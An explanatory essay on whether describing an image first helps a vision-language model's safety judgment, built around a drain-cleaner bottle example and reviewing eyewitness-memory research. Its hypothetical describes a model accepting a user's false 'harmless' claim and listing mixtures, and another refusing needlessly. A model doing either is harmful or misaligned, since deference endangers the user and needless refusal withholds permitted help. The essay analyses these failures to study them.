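# Does describing an image first help or hurt a vision-language model's judgment?

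## What describing first means and how it could help or hurt

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts, answer questions about screenshots and, sometimes, decide whether the thing in a picture is dangerous. The user can have the model answer immediately or describe the picture before answering.

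Asking a model to describe an image before giving it a task is common practice. Google's guide to prompting its Gemini models with files recommends this when answers are too generic. The same guide recommends asking for shorter descriptions when a prompt produces made-up content, since a shorter text leaves less room for invented detail. Its advice implies that describing first can tie answers more closely to the image but can also introduce false statements. Both effects are possible, and which one is stronger matters most when a wrong answer could injure someone.

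### From a picture to an answer, one token at a time

In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder typically cuts the picture into small square patches and converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), called a visual token. Claude's patches are 28 × 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, so a picture of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 visual tokens. For Gemini, Google counts 258 tokens for a picture whose sides are both at most 384 pixels, and 258 for each tile of a larger picture.

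Some detail disappears at this stage. Anthropic's system shrinks images above a size limit, which the company warns can make text less legible. A warning in small print on a tin at the back of a photo may be lost before the model writes anything.

Text also enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the arrangement that the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes as usual, visual tokens and text tokens form one stream, and the model's job is to predict the text tokens in order. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the stream and starts again. With v for the visual tokens, x for the user's text and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the reply, the rule is:

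$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid v, x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The relevant part of the condition for describing first is the end, t₁ to tᵢ₋₁, because each token the model writes becomes input for every token after it. If the second sentence of a reply contains the words "a bottle of water", those words are still in the input when the model writes its recommendation, alongside the user's words and the visual tokens, and the formula does not mark them as a guess.

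The image also stays in the stream. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) point out in *Seeing Is Not Checking* that the model therefore has the evidence needed to refute a false sentence the whole time it is writing. The formula guarantees that this evidence is available, but not that v will outweigh a sentence that contradicts it.

### Grounding, hallucination and false premises

Grounding is the degree to which what a model says or decides depends on what the image shows. The word is also commonly used, as in the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), for locating things in an image, such as finding the right region for the phrase "the bottle on the left". A model could draw a perfect box around a bottle but rely on the user's claim about what is in it. Its answer would then be poorly grounded in the first sense, which is the one that matters for a safety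 judgment.

A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. The most studied kind is object hallucination, which *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines as describing objects that are absent from the image. Wrong colours, wrong positions and imaginary labels are also hallucinations.

An injected premise is a false claim about the image that reaches the model through the user's message or other supplied text. The claim can be implied rather than stated. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the picture contains a newspaper but no magazine, and the question asks about the magazine as if it were there. A model that replies with the magazine's position has accepted the premise and hallucinated an object to fit it. Hallucinations occur in the model's output and don't require a false premise in the input, since models also invent objects unprompted.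 A model can also read a false premise and reject it.

Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. It often includes description, which is different from reasoning. For example, "The bottle is clear plastic and has no label" is description, while "Someone may have refilled it, so its contents are uncertain" is reasoning. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, separates the two by having the model describe each puzzle as if to a reader who cannot see it, then reason, then answer. The description and the answer are scored separately, so a wrong answer after a correct description suggests that the model went wrong after the description step.

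They also warn that in any experiment of this type, the written description may not have caused the answer, even when the two agree. A model can use a detail that it left out of its description, and a model with hidden reasoning may have settled on an answer before writing its first visible word.

### Three procedures

In direct answering, the model receives the image and the question and answers without first writing a description or reasoning. In describing first, it writes what it sees and then answers with the image still available. In caption-only answering, the final answer is based on the written description alone, without the image. *SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety training, compares all three, calling them Direct, DirectCap and Prism. In its Prism procedure, a separate language model that has no access to images receives the caption and answers.

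A single model can do caption-only answering by itself. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the model first answers normally, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it judges the answer harmful, it writes a caption of the image and answers again from the caption, without the image.

A little notation shows how close the last two procedures are. Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, split the path from an image v and a question q to an answer a into two steps, with a written piece of evidence e in between:

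$$P(a \mid v, q) = \sum_{e} P(a \mid e, q)\, P(e \mid v, q)$$

The right-hand factor represents writing the description, and the left-hand factor represents answering. The answering factor does not contain v, so this is caption-only answering. For describing first, P(a | e, q) becomes P(a | v, e, q), and the added v is the only formal difference. If in practice a model does not use the image once it has written the description, v drops out again and describing first becomes caption-only answering.

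Liu and colleagues set two requirements for good evidence. It should be sufficient, so that someone with only the evidence e and the question q could reach nearly the same answer as someone who has the picture. It should also depend on the image, so that two pictures with different correct answers lead to different evidence. A description that repeats the user's claim fails the second requirement because it would be the same whatever the photo showed.

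Descriptions also differ in whether the writer has seen the question. *PromptCap* (2022) contrasts question-aware captions with generic ones, which answer only "what does the image describe?". Gou and colleagues include the user's question in the caption prompt because a caption written without it may leave out details needed to answer it. The prompt in *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) also includes the question, and tells the model not to answer it but to describe everything visible that could be relevant, copying any text exactly.

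A model that describes the image without seeing the question may leave out the can at the edge of the frame. Seeing the question tells it where to look, but also exposes it to any false claim the question contains. A popular argument for describing first is that it records what the image shows before a misleading claim can influence the model. The argument holds only if the model writes the description in a separate step, without the user's message. Adding "describe the image first" to a message that also contains the claim does not achieve this, because the claim is already in x when the model picks the first token of its description.

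### The bottle on the workbench

Suppose a user sends a photo of a workbench with an unlabelled clear plastic bottle, half full of colourless liquid, next to an open can of drain cleaner and a wet funnel. Somebody has poured drain cleaner into the bottle, but the user writes that the bottle is harmless and asks what can be mixed with the liquid. The user's false claim is an injected premise.

The photo gives good reason to doubt the user, though it does not prove what the liquid is. A well-grounded answer would therefore decline to suggest mixtures, explain that the bottle has no label and stands beside a corrosive product, and tell the user how to store the bottle or find out what it holds.

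A second photo illustrates a case where refusal would be needless. The bench is the same, but the can and funnel are gone and the bottle is sealed, with a printed label that reads "distilled water". The user makes the same claim, and this time it is true, so a good answer helps the user.

| Description | What the model writes before answering | Decision that follows from the words | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
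| Accurate (first photo) | An unlabelled bottle of clear liquid beside an open can of drain cleaner and a wet funnel | No mixtures; advice on storing and identifying the liquid | None |
| Hazard omitted (first photo) | A workbench with hand tools and a plastic bottle of clear liquid | A list of things to mix with it | Unsafe help |
| Hazard invented (second photo) | A bottle with a skull-and-crossbones sticker | Refusal | Needless refusal |
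| User's claim copied in (first photo) | A bottle of harmless liquid next to some tools | A list of things to mix with it | Unsafe help |

An omitted hazard is the hardest of these failures to notice, because everything in the description is true. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety questions, includes many cases where the risk lies in a fine visual detail that captions tend to miss. In caption-only answering, the model has no way to learn about the drain cleaner if the text leaves it out. When the model describes first, it still has the image and could notice the can while answering.

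Copying the user's claim into the description also leads to the same bad advice. Lyu and colleagues distinguish false claims in the user's message from false claims in the model's own writing, since a model might follow the first kind to comply with the user and the second because it looks like a finding. Copying turns the first kind into the second, so the user's opinion that the liquid is "harmless" now reads as an observation, although a photograph of a clear liquid can't show that. A person who audits the exchange later may also mistake it for visual evidence.

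A grader can easily mis-score the invented hazard. If the model had hallucinated the skull-and-crossbones sticker on the first photo, it would have refused to suggest mixtures, and a grader who counts refusals would have marked that correct. Only the harmless photo exposes the mistake. Ma and colleagues raise the same concern about training, where rewarding safety but not helpfulness can favour refusals in general. A test with only dangerous pictures cannot distinguish a model that recognises hazards from one that refuses everything.

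Even an accurate description doesn't guarantee good judgment. A model can describe the can and the funnel correctly and still list mixtures, because it fails to draw the inference or defers to the user.

### Two predictions

Describing first could help because it separates observation from judgment. A model that answers directly has to do both at once, and the wording of the question can push it toward a particular kind of answer. Asked "What can I mix with it?", for example, it is likely to produce a list. Describing the image doesn't call for a list, and it lets the model mention the can of drain cleaner before it starts to answer. A developer can also check the description. If the can is missing, the model probably failed to see it, though the warning from *VRIQ* applies.

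Describing first might also make a model safer. Vision-language models inherit much of their behaviour from language models that learned from text to refuse harmful requests. Gou and colleagues suggest that adding an image shifts the model's internal representations away from those on which it learned to refuse, so it stops refusing. Turning the picture into words would put the hazard back into the form used in that training. Safety training has dealt with the words "drain cleaner", but it may not have dealt with a few dozen image patches of a red can. This argument favours caption-only answering at least as much as describing first, since Gou and colleagues attribute the problem to the image itself.

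Describing an image first could also hurt, because a description leaves out details. Liu and colleagues argue that no finite description can record all of an image's objects, relations and spatial details. More training in captioning would not remove that limit. A three-sentence caption might take eighty tokens, while a photo of modest size might take well over a thousand. The describer therefore has to choose what to include before judging what matters.

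Information lost in the description would do little harm if the model went back to the image, but it may not. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) proposes that a caption competes with the image for attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it picks the next one. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, argues that writing turns a perception problem into a transcription problem, in which the answer follows the written sentence even where the image contradicts it. Zhang calls this text lock-in and likens it to verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes a person worse at recognising it later. The opposite behaviour is re-grounding, in which the model consults the image again when it answers and lets the image override the text.

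Both predictions assume that written words steer what comes after them. They differ on how good those words are and whether the model can still use the image to correct them. In a hypothetical example, a model answers correctly for 80 of 100 bench photos when it answers directly, and writes an adequate description for 70 of the 100. If we generously assume that an adequate description always leads to the right decision, describing first scores 70 when the model never re-grounds, which is worse than answering directly. If the model re-grounds on half of the 30 bad descriptions, describing first scores 85, which is better. Caption-only answering stays near 70 either way because the model has no image to check.

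## Experiments on people: describing a face and then recognising it

Zhang likens text lock-in to verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face can make a person worse at recognising it later. This effect first appeared in an experiment on eyewitness memory, and it is surprising because recalling something usually strengthens the memory of it. Witnesses have to answer from memory, whereas a model still has the image, but the experiments show that a person's own words can affect a later visual judgment.

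### The robbery video

In Study 1 of *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990), participants watched a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery, then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. For the next five minutes, half of them wrote a description of the robber, while the other half, the control group, listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at a line-up of eight photographs that included the robber, and either picked a face or answered that the robber was not there. About 64% of the control group picked the robber, compared with 39% of those who had written a description.

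In Study 4, participants instead wrote their descriptions or lists straight after the video, then did a 10-minute filler task before the line-up. The robber was picked by 71% of controls and 49% of describers, a difference of 22 points. The two groups had only 75 people between them, so this estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1 point to 44 points.

Other psychologists repeated the experiment with mixed success. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification*, combined 29 comparisons with 2,018 participants and found that describing a face had a small negative effect on recognising it later (Fisher's Zr = −0.12, nearly equal to an ordinary correlation at this size). Overshadowing was more likely when the line-up came immediately after the description, and when people were instructed to elaborate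 rather than recall freely.

In their *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) re-analysed the same data as a difference in percentage correct and got a deficit of about 12 percentage points. That may still be too high, since they cite an analysis by Francis that found more statistically significant results in this literature than such small samples should produce, probably because experiments that found no effect often went unpublished.

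### Thirty-one laboratories and a mistake in the protocol

Alogna and colleagues repeated the robbery experiment with the original video and line-up photographs to determine the size of the effect. Every laboratory registered its plan in advance, so none could leave out a disappointing result.

The organisers meant to repeat Study 1, but their protocol accidentally put the description before the filler task, as in Study 4. One of the laboratories noticed the mistake. Before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers decided to add another round with the intended order. In both rounds, controls listed countries and capitals, and the filler task was a 20-minute crossword.

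| | Immediate description | Delayed description |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tasks | Video, description, crossword, line-up | Video, crossword, description, line-up |
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| Describers who picked the robber | 51% | 38% |
| Controls who picked the robber | 55% | 54% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.9) | −16.3 (−20.5 to −12.1) |

The analysis of the immediate round included 1,873 describers and 1,854 controls. For the delayed round, the protocol called for at least 30 people per group at each of the 22 laboratories, or at least 1,320 in total. The controls did about equally well in both rounds, so the change in order mainly affected the describers.

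It took this many participants to detect the 4-point effect. In the immediate round, every laboratory's confidence interval included zero, and describers did better than controls in ten laboratories. Zwaan, a psychologist whose laboratory took part, expected to find no effect and found none, but accepted the effect after seeing the combined result. In the delayed round, describers did worse in all 22 laboratories, by 1 to 29 points. A separate online experiment followed the same pattern, with describers 6 points better than controls after an immediate description and 11 points worse after a delayed one.

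These results suggest that the 16-point effect is unlikely to be a fluke. Their scope is narrow despite the number of laboratories, because every participant watched the same video and saw the same eight faces. Nearly all the participants analysed were students, and all were white. The analysis was restricted by race because the robber was white and earlier work suggested that the effect is weaker for faces of another race.

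The two rounds can't show which interval is responsible for the harm, because moving the crossword changed both. It lengthened the gap between seeing the robber and describing him, and removed the gap between describing him and seeing the line-up. The difference matters for police work as well as for theory. If the harm comes from facing a line-up immediately after giving a description, it has little practical importance, because police rarely hold line-ups that soon. If it comes from describing a face some time after seeing it, it could affect most witnesses, since few give a description the moment a crime ends.

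Schooler (2014) also points out in *Turning the Lens*, a commentary on the replication, that such a small change in procedure may explain why other researchers had struggled to reproduce the effect.

### Worse memory or more caution

The robber was in every line-up in the two 1990 studies and in the replication, so "not present" was always a wrong answer. A lower score among describers could mean that they remembered the face less well, or that they remembered it equally well but were more reluctant to pick anyone. The same reluctance would protect an innocent suspect.

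The errors in the replication suggest that some of the effect is reluctance to pick anyone. Among people who failed to pick the robber, those who had described the face were less likely than controls to pick someone else and more likely to answer "not present". The difference was about 12 points in the immediate round and 15 in the delayed round. Study 1 had shown no such difference.

Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. It assumes that each face feels familiar to some degree, that the robber's face feels more familiar on average, and that a witness makes an identification when the feeling passes a threshold. For a test with a single photograph, called a showup, the standard measure of discrimination is:

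$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the proportion of people who identify the robber when the photo shows him, F is the proportion who identify an innocent person when it does not, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Raising the threshold for making an identification lowers both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged. A real loss of discrimination lowers d′. Calculating d′ requires tests in which the robber is absent.

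Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes added those tests in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. They used the same robbery video in four experiments with about 3,900 participants in total. They reduced the line-up to six faces so that they had enough photographs to replace the robber.

| Test | Description | Correct identifications (describers / controls) | False identifications (describers / controls) | Discrimination among describers |
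|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up | Immediate | 52% / 49% | 9% / 11% | No significant difference |
| Line-up | Delayed | 38% / 62% | 7% / 9% | Worse |
| Showup | Immediate | 57% / 65% | 18% / 29% | No significant difference |
| Showup | Delayed | 43% / 68% | 17% / 25% | Worse |

The showup with an immediate description shows why correct identifications alone can mislead. Describers identified the robber less often than controls, which looks like overshadowing, but they also accused far fewer innocent people. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.09 for describers and 0.94 for controls, so describers were no worse at discriminating. With a delayed description they were worse, with a d′ of about 0.78 compared with 1.14 for controls. Wilson and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a fuller analysis that used participants' confidence ratings.

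They conclude that describing a face makes people more cautious no matter when they do it, but harms discrimination only after a delay. The conclusion about discrimination is less secure. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (2022) used the delayed order with a different crime video. Describers of all ages again made fewer correct identifications, but this time they appeared to do so because they were more cautious, with no change in discrimination.

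In *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, Smith and Flowe (2015) compared different instructions for describing the culprit. People who described him freely discriminated less well than controls. People told to report everything were more cautious than those who described him freely, but discriminated about as well. People warned to report only accurate information discriminated better than those given either of the other instructions.

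Even if describing a face truly reduces discrimination, identifications made afterwards can still be reliable. Mickes and Wixted argue that a lower rate of correct identifications after a description doesn't by itself justify giving those identifications less weight. In the delayed line-up experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who had described the robber picked him less often than controls did. When they identified a suspect with high confidence, though, the suspect was guilty 91% of the time, compared with 95% for controls, and the difference was not significant.

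### The words interfere with the visual memory

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally attributed the effect to the content of the description. In their account, a witness puts their visual memory of the face into words, which leave out subtle details and may add wrong ones. At the line-up, the witness relies partly on this verbal version and confuses it with what they saw.

If this is correct, the harm should be greatest when people perceive more than they can put into words. Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, review several tests of this prediction. In one, Melcher and Schooler had people taste a wine, either describe it or do another task, and then try to find the same wine among others. Describing the wine made regular drinkers without training worse at recognising it. It didn't impair trained experts, who had the vocabulary, or people who didn't drink wine, who presumably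 noticed less.

The drinkers had chosen their own level of expertise, so Melcher and Schooler then ran an experiment on mushrooms in which they assigned the training. Describing a mushroom hurt people with perceptual training and helped people who had learned concepts they could put into words.

Pushing people to say more than they remember should also impair recognition more. In *The influence of retrieval processes in verbal overshadowing* (2001), Meissner, Brigham and Kelley found the strongest overshadowing when participants had to fill 25 lines with description, even if that meant guessing. They propose that whether describing a memory helps or hurts depends on how people retrieve it.

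Wilson and colleagues found a reason why delay might matter. People who described the robber immediately used more words that distinguished him from the other men in the line-up than people who waited, but about as many words that fitted everyone. The researchers then gave single descriptions to 128 people who had not seen the video and asked them to choose from the eight faces. Of those given an immediate description, 14% chose the robber, compared with 3% of those given a delayed one. The 14% is close to what guessing would produce, so even the immediate descriptions were poor guides to the face. The comparison still suggests that a witness who relies on a delayed description has vaguer words to work from.

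The visual memory of a face probably survives describing it. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997), in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, recount another experiment from 1990 in which giving participants only a short time to recognise the face reduced the impairment. This fits the idea that people access the visual memory first and a competing verbal version afterwards.

Interference from wrong words does not easily explain two other results. If bad descriptions cause bad identifications, people who write better descriptions should do better at the line-up, but many studies found no such relationship. A meta-analytic review by Meissner, Sporer and Susa (2008) found that the strength of the relationship depended on the type of experiment and the delays between tasks.

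The harm also extends to things people didn't describe. Dodson, Johnson and Schooler showed people a male face and a female face, and describing either one impaired memory for both. Westerman and Larsen found that describing a car impaired recognition of a face. That result can't easily be explained by people mistaking an inaccurate description for their memory of the face, because they had described a car.

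### Describing changes how people look at faces

A competing explanation accounts for this spread. People recognise faces mainly by the overall arrangement of features, which is hard to put into words. To describe a face, they have to consider the eyes, nose and mouth one at a time. At the line-up, they may keep focusing on separate features when they would do better to look at whole faces. On this explanation, the content of the description doesn't matter, so describing one face can impair recognition of another.

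The best evidence comes from an experiment in which nobody described the face. Macrae and Lewis showed people the robbery video, then showed some of them large letters made of smaller ones, such as a big S made of little Js. People who read out the large letters later identified the robber more often than controls, while people who read out the small letters did so less often. Attention to small parts was apparently enough to produce something like overshadowing.

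This explanation also fits Fallshore and Schooler's finding that describing a face impaired recognition only when the face was of the participant's own race. People tend to look at faces of other races feature by feature anyway, so describing one would change little. The explanation also predicts that the harm will wear off as people return to their usual way of looking. Finger found that the harm disappeared when participants listened to music or worked on a maze between describing the face and the recognition test.

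Chin and Schooler acknowledge that hardly anyone has measured the proposed shift directly. The shift also doesn't explain why putting a picture into words while first looking at it can impair later mental imagery, since people then process the picture verbally from the start.

The replication fits both explanations. A 20-minute wait before the description gives the witness time to forget what was distinctive about the face, which makes the words less useful. A line-up immediately after the description leaves the witness no time to stop thinking about the face as separate features. The delayed round had both the wait and the immediate line-up, so we can't tell from its 16-point effect which explanation is right.

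### Describing makes people cautious

Clare and Lewandowsky proposed that describing a face makes witnesses less willing to pick anyone, rather than changing their memory of the face. Describing a stranger's face is difficult, which may make witnesses doubt how well they remember it, so they require a stronger feeling of familiarity before they choose.

Their experiments supported two predictions. When the culprit was absent from the line-up, describers were more accurate than controls because they more often declined to choose. When participants had to pick a face, the effect disappeared. Describers' reluctance to choose also explains the extra "not present" answers in the replication and why describers made fewer identifications of every kind in the immediate showup.

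Caution can't be the whole explanation. Other experiments, including two that Schooler worked on after 1990, found overshadowing even when participants had to choose a face. Brown and Lloyd-Jones showed people 13 faces and had them describe only the last. They found that describing it made people worse at telling all 13 faces from new ones, and the threshold for choosing did not account for this. Wilson and colleagues' experiments with a delay also suggest that something besides caution is involved.

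Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to operate in different situations. That seems the most reasonable reading. Caution explains many of the missed identifications, but not why people get worse at telling the face they saw from other faces. Inaccurate descriptions can't explain why people also get worse at recognising faces that nobody described.

### When describing helps

Description can also improve recognition, an effect called verbal facilitation. In a typical experiment, participants see a series of faces and describe some of them immediately after each one disappears. They later recognise the described faces better than faces after which they did another task, such as counting backwards. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, note that this happens even when people don't know in advance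 that they will have to describe a face. Their review of earlier work links facilitation to a short gap between seeing and describing a face and a longer gap between describing and recognising it. The replication's immediate round had this timing but still showed a small deficit.

Describing a face may help by making people encode it more thoroughly or by giving them extra cues for retrieving it. In an earlier experiment, Weatherford tested what kind of memory improves, using composite faces that combined the eyes and mouth of one studied face with the nose and outline of another. Participants had to accept the composites in one test and reject them in the other. People who had only counted or done sums responded in much the same way to both instructions. People who had described the original faces followed each instruction better, which suggests that they recalled specific details rather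 than relying on a general feeling of familiarity.

Studies disagree about what a helpful description should contain. Some find that people who list more details recognise faces better, and others find no relationship. Results also conflict on whether overall impressions, such as how honest someone looks, help more than separate features. Police usually need the features to find a suspect and assemble a line-up, whatever effect describing them has on the witness.

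## Experiments on people: witness interviews and misleading questions

Police use line-ups to test whether a witness can recognise a face, but they also interview witnesses to find out what happened. Research on these interviews is closer to the case of the bottle on the workbench. It covers how to get a full description from someone and what happens when a question contains something false.

### The cognitive interview

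The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview to help witnesses remember more than they do when an interviewer asks a rapid series of specific questions. In the first step, mental context reinstatement, the interviewer asks the witness to picture the place and recall what they were thinking and feeling there, because people remember more easily when they have some of the original cues. The interviewer then tells the witness to report everything, even details that seem trivial or incomplete. Witnesses can't know what matters to an investigation, and one minor detail may bring back another.

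Two more techniques ask the witness to recount the event again in a different way. In one, the witness tells the story backwards, which makes it harder to fill gaps with what usually happens in a robbery. In the other, the witness describes the scene as someone else there would have seen it, which may bring up details that the first telling missed but also invites guesswork. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes context reinstatement and the instruction to report everything as the most widely used and most effective parts of the method.

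Fisher and Geiselman later added advice on running the conversation. In this enhanced version, the interviewer builds rapport, lets the witness talk without interruption, and asks specific questions only after the open account. This order keeps the interviewer's assumptions out of the account for as long as possible.

Köhnken and colleagues (1999), in *The cognitive interview*, combined 55 comparisons covering nearly 2,500 interviewees. Compared with a control interview, the cognitive interview produced many more correct details (d = 0.87, where d is the difference between group averages in standard deviations) and slightly more errors (d = 0.28). About 85% of the details were correct in cognitive interviews and 82% in standard ones. The enhanced cognitive interview produced more errors than the original version.

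In *The Cognitive Interview*, Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) reviewed 25 years of research, including 65 experiments, and also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. They found no difference in confabulation, which means inventing a detail, such as a hat the robber never wore, rather than getting a real one wrong, such as the color of his coat.

Errors can increase while accuracy holds steady because accuracy is a proportion:

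$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct details}}{\text{correct details} + \text{errors}}$$

Suppose a standard interview yields 41 correct details and 9 errors, and a cognitive interview yields 68 and 12. Accuracy rises from 82% to 85%, but the police also get three more false details. Whether the cognitive interview is better depends on which details are wrong. A wrong shoe colour may not matter, while a wrong number plate could lead police to an innocent driver.

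Horry and colleagues suggest that when correct details and errors increase together, people have probably lowered their threshold for reporting what comes to mind. People have a similar threshold for choosing a face in a line-up, but describing a face seems to raise it. A lower threshold can't fully explain the effect of the cognitive interview, though. On its own, it should reduce accuracy, because witnesses would add the details they are least sure of. Accuracy didn't fall, so the interview techniques probably also help people remember more.

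### Questions that presuppose something false

An interviewer can also add to a witness's account by accident. The question "How fast was the car going when it ran the stop sign?" makes sense only if there was a stop sign. Linguists call such a condition a presupposition. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes four experiments with 490 people that tested how presuppositions in questions affect later answers.

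In the best-known experiment, 150 students watched a video of a car accident and answered ten questions about it. Half were asked how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road". The other half were asked the same question without the mention of a barn. The video showed no barn, but a week later 17.3% of the students who had read about one said they had seen it, compared with 2.7% of the others.

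To test whether the word "barn" had merely stuck in people's minds, Loftus showed three groups of 50 people a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered questions that presupposed five things missing from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Another group answered direct questions about the same things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" The control group answered only filler questions. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions.

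| Missing from the film | "Yes" after no mention | "Yes" after a direct question | "Yes" after a presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Presuppositions clearly increased false reports, while direct questions made no statistically significant difference compared with the control group. Expectations also mattered, since a quarter of the control group remembered a woman pushing the carriage when the film showed a man. Even after a presupposition, about seven in ten answers were correct.

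A false presupposition can also shift a witness's judgment even if the witness doesn't repeat it. In another of the experiments, students saw eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a question that mentioned either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the "four" group recalled 6.4 demonstrators on average and the "twelve" group recalled 8.85. The difference remained when Loftus excluded everyone who had answered with the number from their question.

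Loftus concluded that people add the presupposed object to their memory of the event and later "see" it there. But people might also answer "yes" because they trust the questioner more than their own hazy memory. Dodd, a psychologist at the University of Utah who examined this research, says listeners are likely to treat a presupposition as fact when they have no independent way to check it.

Later work supports a mixture of the two explanations. Psychologists call the loss of accuracy after exposure to false details the misinformation effect. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, found an average effect of g = 0.735 (g is similar to d). Warning people after they had been exposed to the misinformation reduced the effect. A warning can't restore a lost memory, so some of those people must still have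 had better information that they wouldn't have used without the warning.

### An account given before the misinformation

If false details distort memory by filling gaps in it, witnesses who record what they saw before hearing such details should be less vulnerable to them. The same logic is a reason to have models describe an image before judging it. In experiments with people, recording first has sometimes protected memory, sometimes harmed it and sometimes had no effect.

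The evidence for protection comes mainly from the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet for incidents with more witnesses than the police can interview promptly. Like the cognitive interview, it asks witnesses to mentally recreate the context of the event and report everything they remember. It also tells them not to guess. After they describe the event freely, it asks them to say more about the people involved, sketch the scene and add details that witnesses often leave out, such as the weather. In *Protecting eyewitness evidence* (Gabbert, Hope and Fisher, 2009), people who used the booklet performed as well as people who had a cognitive interview.

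Gabbert, Hope and colleagues (2012) then tested whether the self-administered interview booklet protects against misinformation (*Protecting against misleading post-event information with a self-administered interview*). Participants watched a simulated crime, and half completed the booklet immediately. After a delay, all participants encountered false details, in a news report in one study and in misleading questions in the other. In both studies, those who had completed the booklet forgot less and resisted the misinformation better.

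In both of these studies, people who had used the booklet later recalled more correct details, but they made fewer errors in only one, according to the averages that Horry and colleagues give. After the news report, booklet users recalled 86 correct details, compared with 48 for the others, but made no fewer errors in total (3.5 compared with 2.4). After the misleading questions, they recalled 26 correct details compared with 11, and made fewer errors (2.9 compared with 4.2). The error counts include every kind of error, so they don't measure how much misinformation people accepted.

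Across all the studies in their meta-analysis, Horry and colleagues found that an initial booklet led to more correct details in a later account (d = 0.56) and raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Two of the authors, Gabbert and Hope, helped develop the booklet and share its copyright, though police and researchers can use it for free. Studies by the booklet's developers tended to find a larger gain in correct details, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

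In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) found that recalling an event soon after seeing it made people more susceptible to later misinformation, though they had expected it to protect them. They showed 36 students a 40-minute episode of the television thriller *24*. Half then answered questions about 24 details, such as what a terrorist used to knock out a flight attendant, while the rest played Tetris. After about 25 minutes of other tasks, everyone heard a spoken summary of the episode. It repeated eight of the details correctly, left out eight and changed eight, for example by replacing the terrorist's hypodermic syringe with a chloroform rag.

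On a final test, students who had taken the early test were about 20 percentage points more likely to report the false details as part of the episode. Chan and colleagues found the same increase in 60 older adults. Chan and Langley (2011), in *Paradoxical Effects of Testing*, call this effect retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

Chan and colleagues ran another experiment to find out why. This time they told 48 students to report everything they remembered for each question, whether it came from the episode or the summary. The early test raised recall by 13 points for details the summary had left out, so it did strengthen memory. For details the summary had changed, it raised correct recall by only 2 points and recall of the false version by 21.

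They propose two mechanisms. Answering a question about the syringe may draw attention to that detail, so the listener learns the false version better when they hear it in the summary. Retrieving a memory may also make it temporarily easier to disrupt. The second explanation is less certain, because the better-learned false detail could simply have made the true one harder to recall on the final test.

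*The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect* (Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson, 2024) found neither protection nor harm from recalling an event before reading false details about it. The 141 participants watched a video of a burglary, then completed the Self-Administered Interview booklet, wrote a free account or did no recall task. One to two weeks later, they read a news article with eight false details and took a multiple-choice test. The three groups chose the false details 29.7%, 28.4% and 28.5% of the time. With 40 to 58 people per group, the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points, but probably not one as large as Chan and colleagues found.

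| Experiment | Early account | Source of the false details | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabbert and colleagues, study 1 | Self-Administered Interview | News report | More resistance |
| Gabbert and colleagues, study 2 | Self-Administered Interview | Misleading questions | More resistance |
| Chan and colleagues | Answers to specific questions | Spoken summary | About 20 points more misinformation |
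| Bird and colleagues | Self-Administered Interview or free account | News article | No clear difference |

### When early recall protects and when it harms

The type of early recall may matter. Chan and colleagues asked about the details that the summary later changed, which made the false versions more noticeable. In a free account, a witness may never mention a changed detail such as the syringe. Chan and colleagues suggest that this may make harm harder to find after free recall. It would also help explain the results with the booklet, which begins with an open account.

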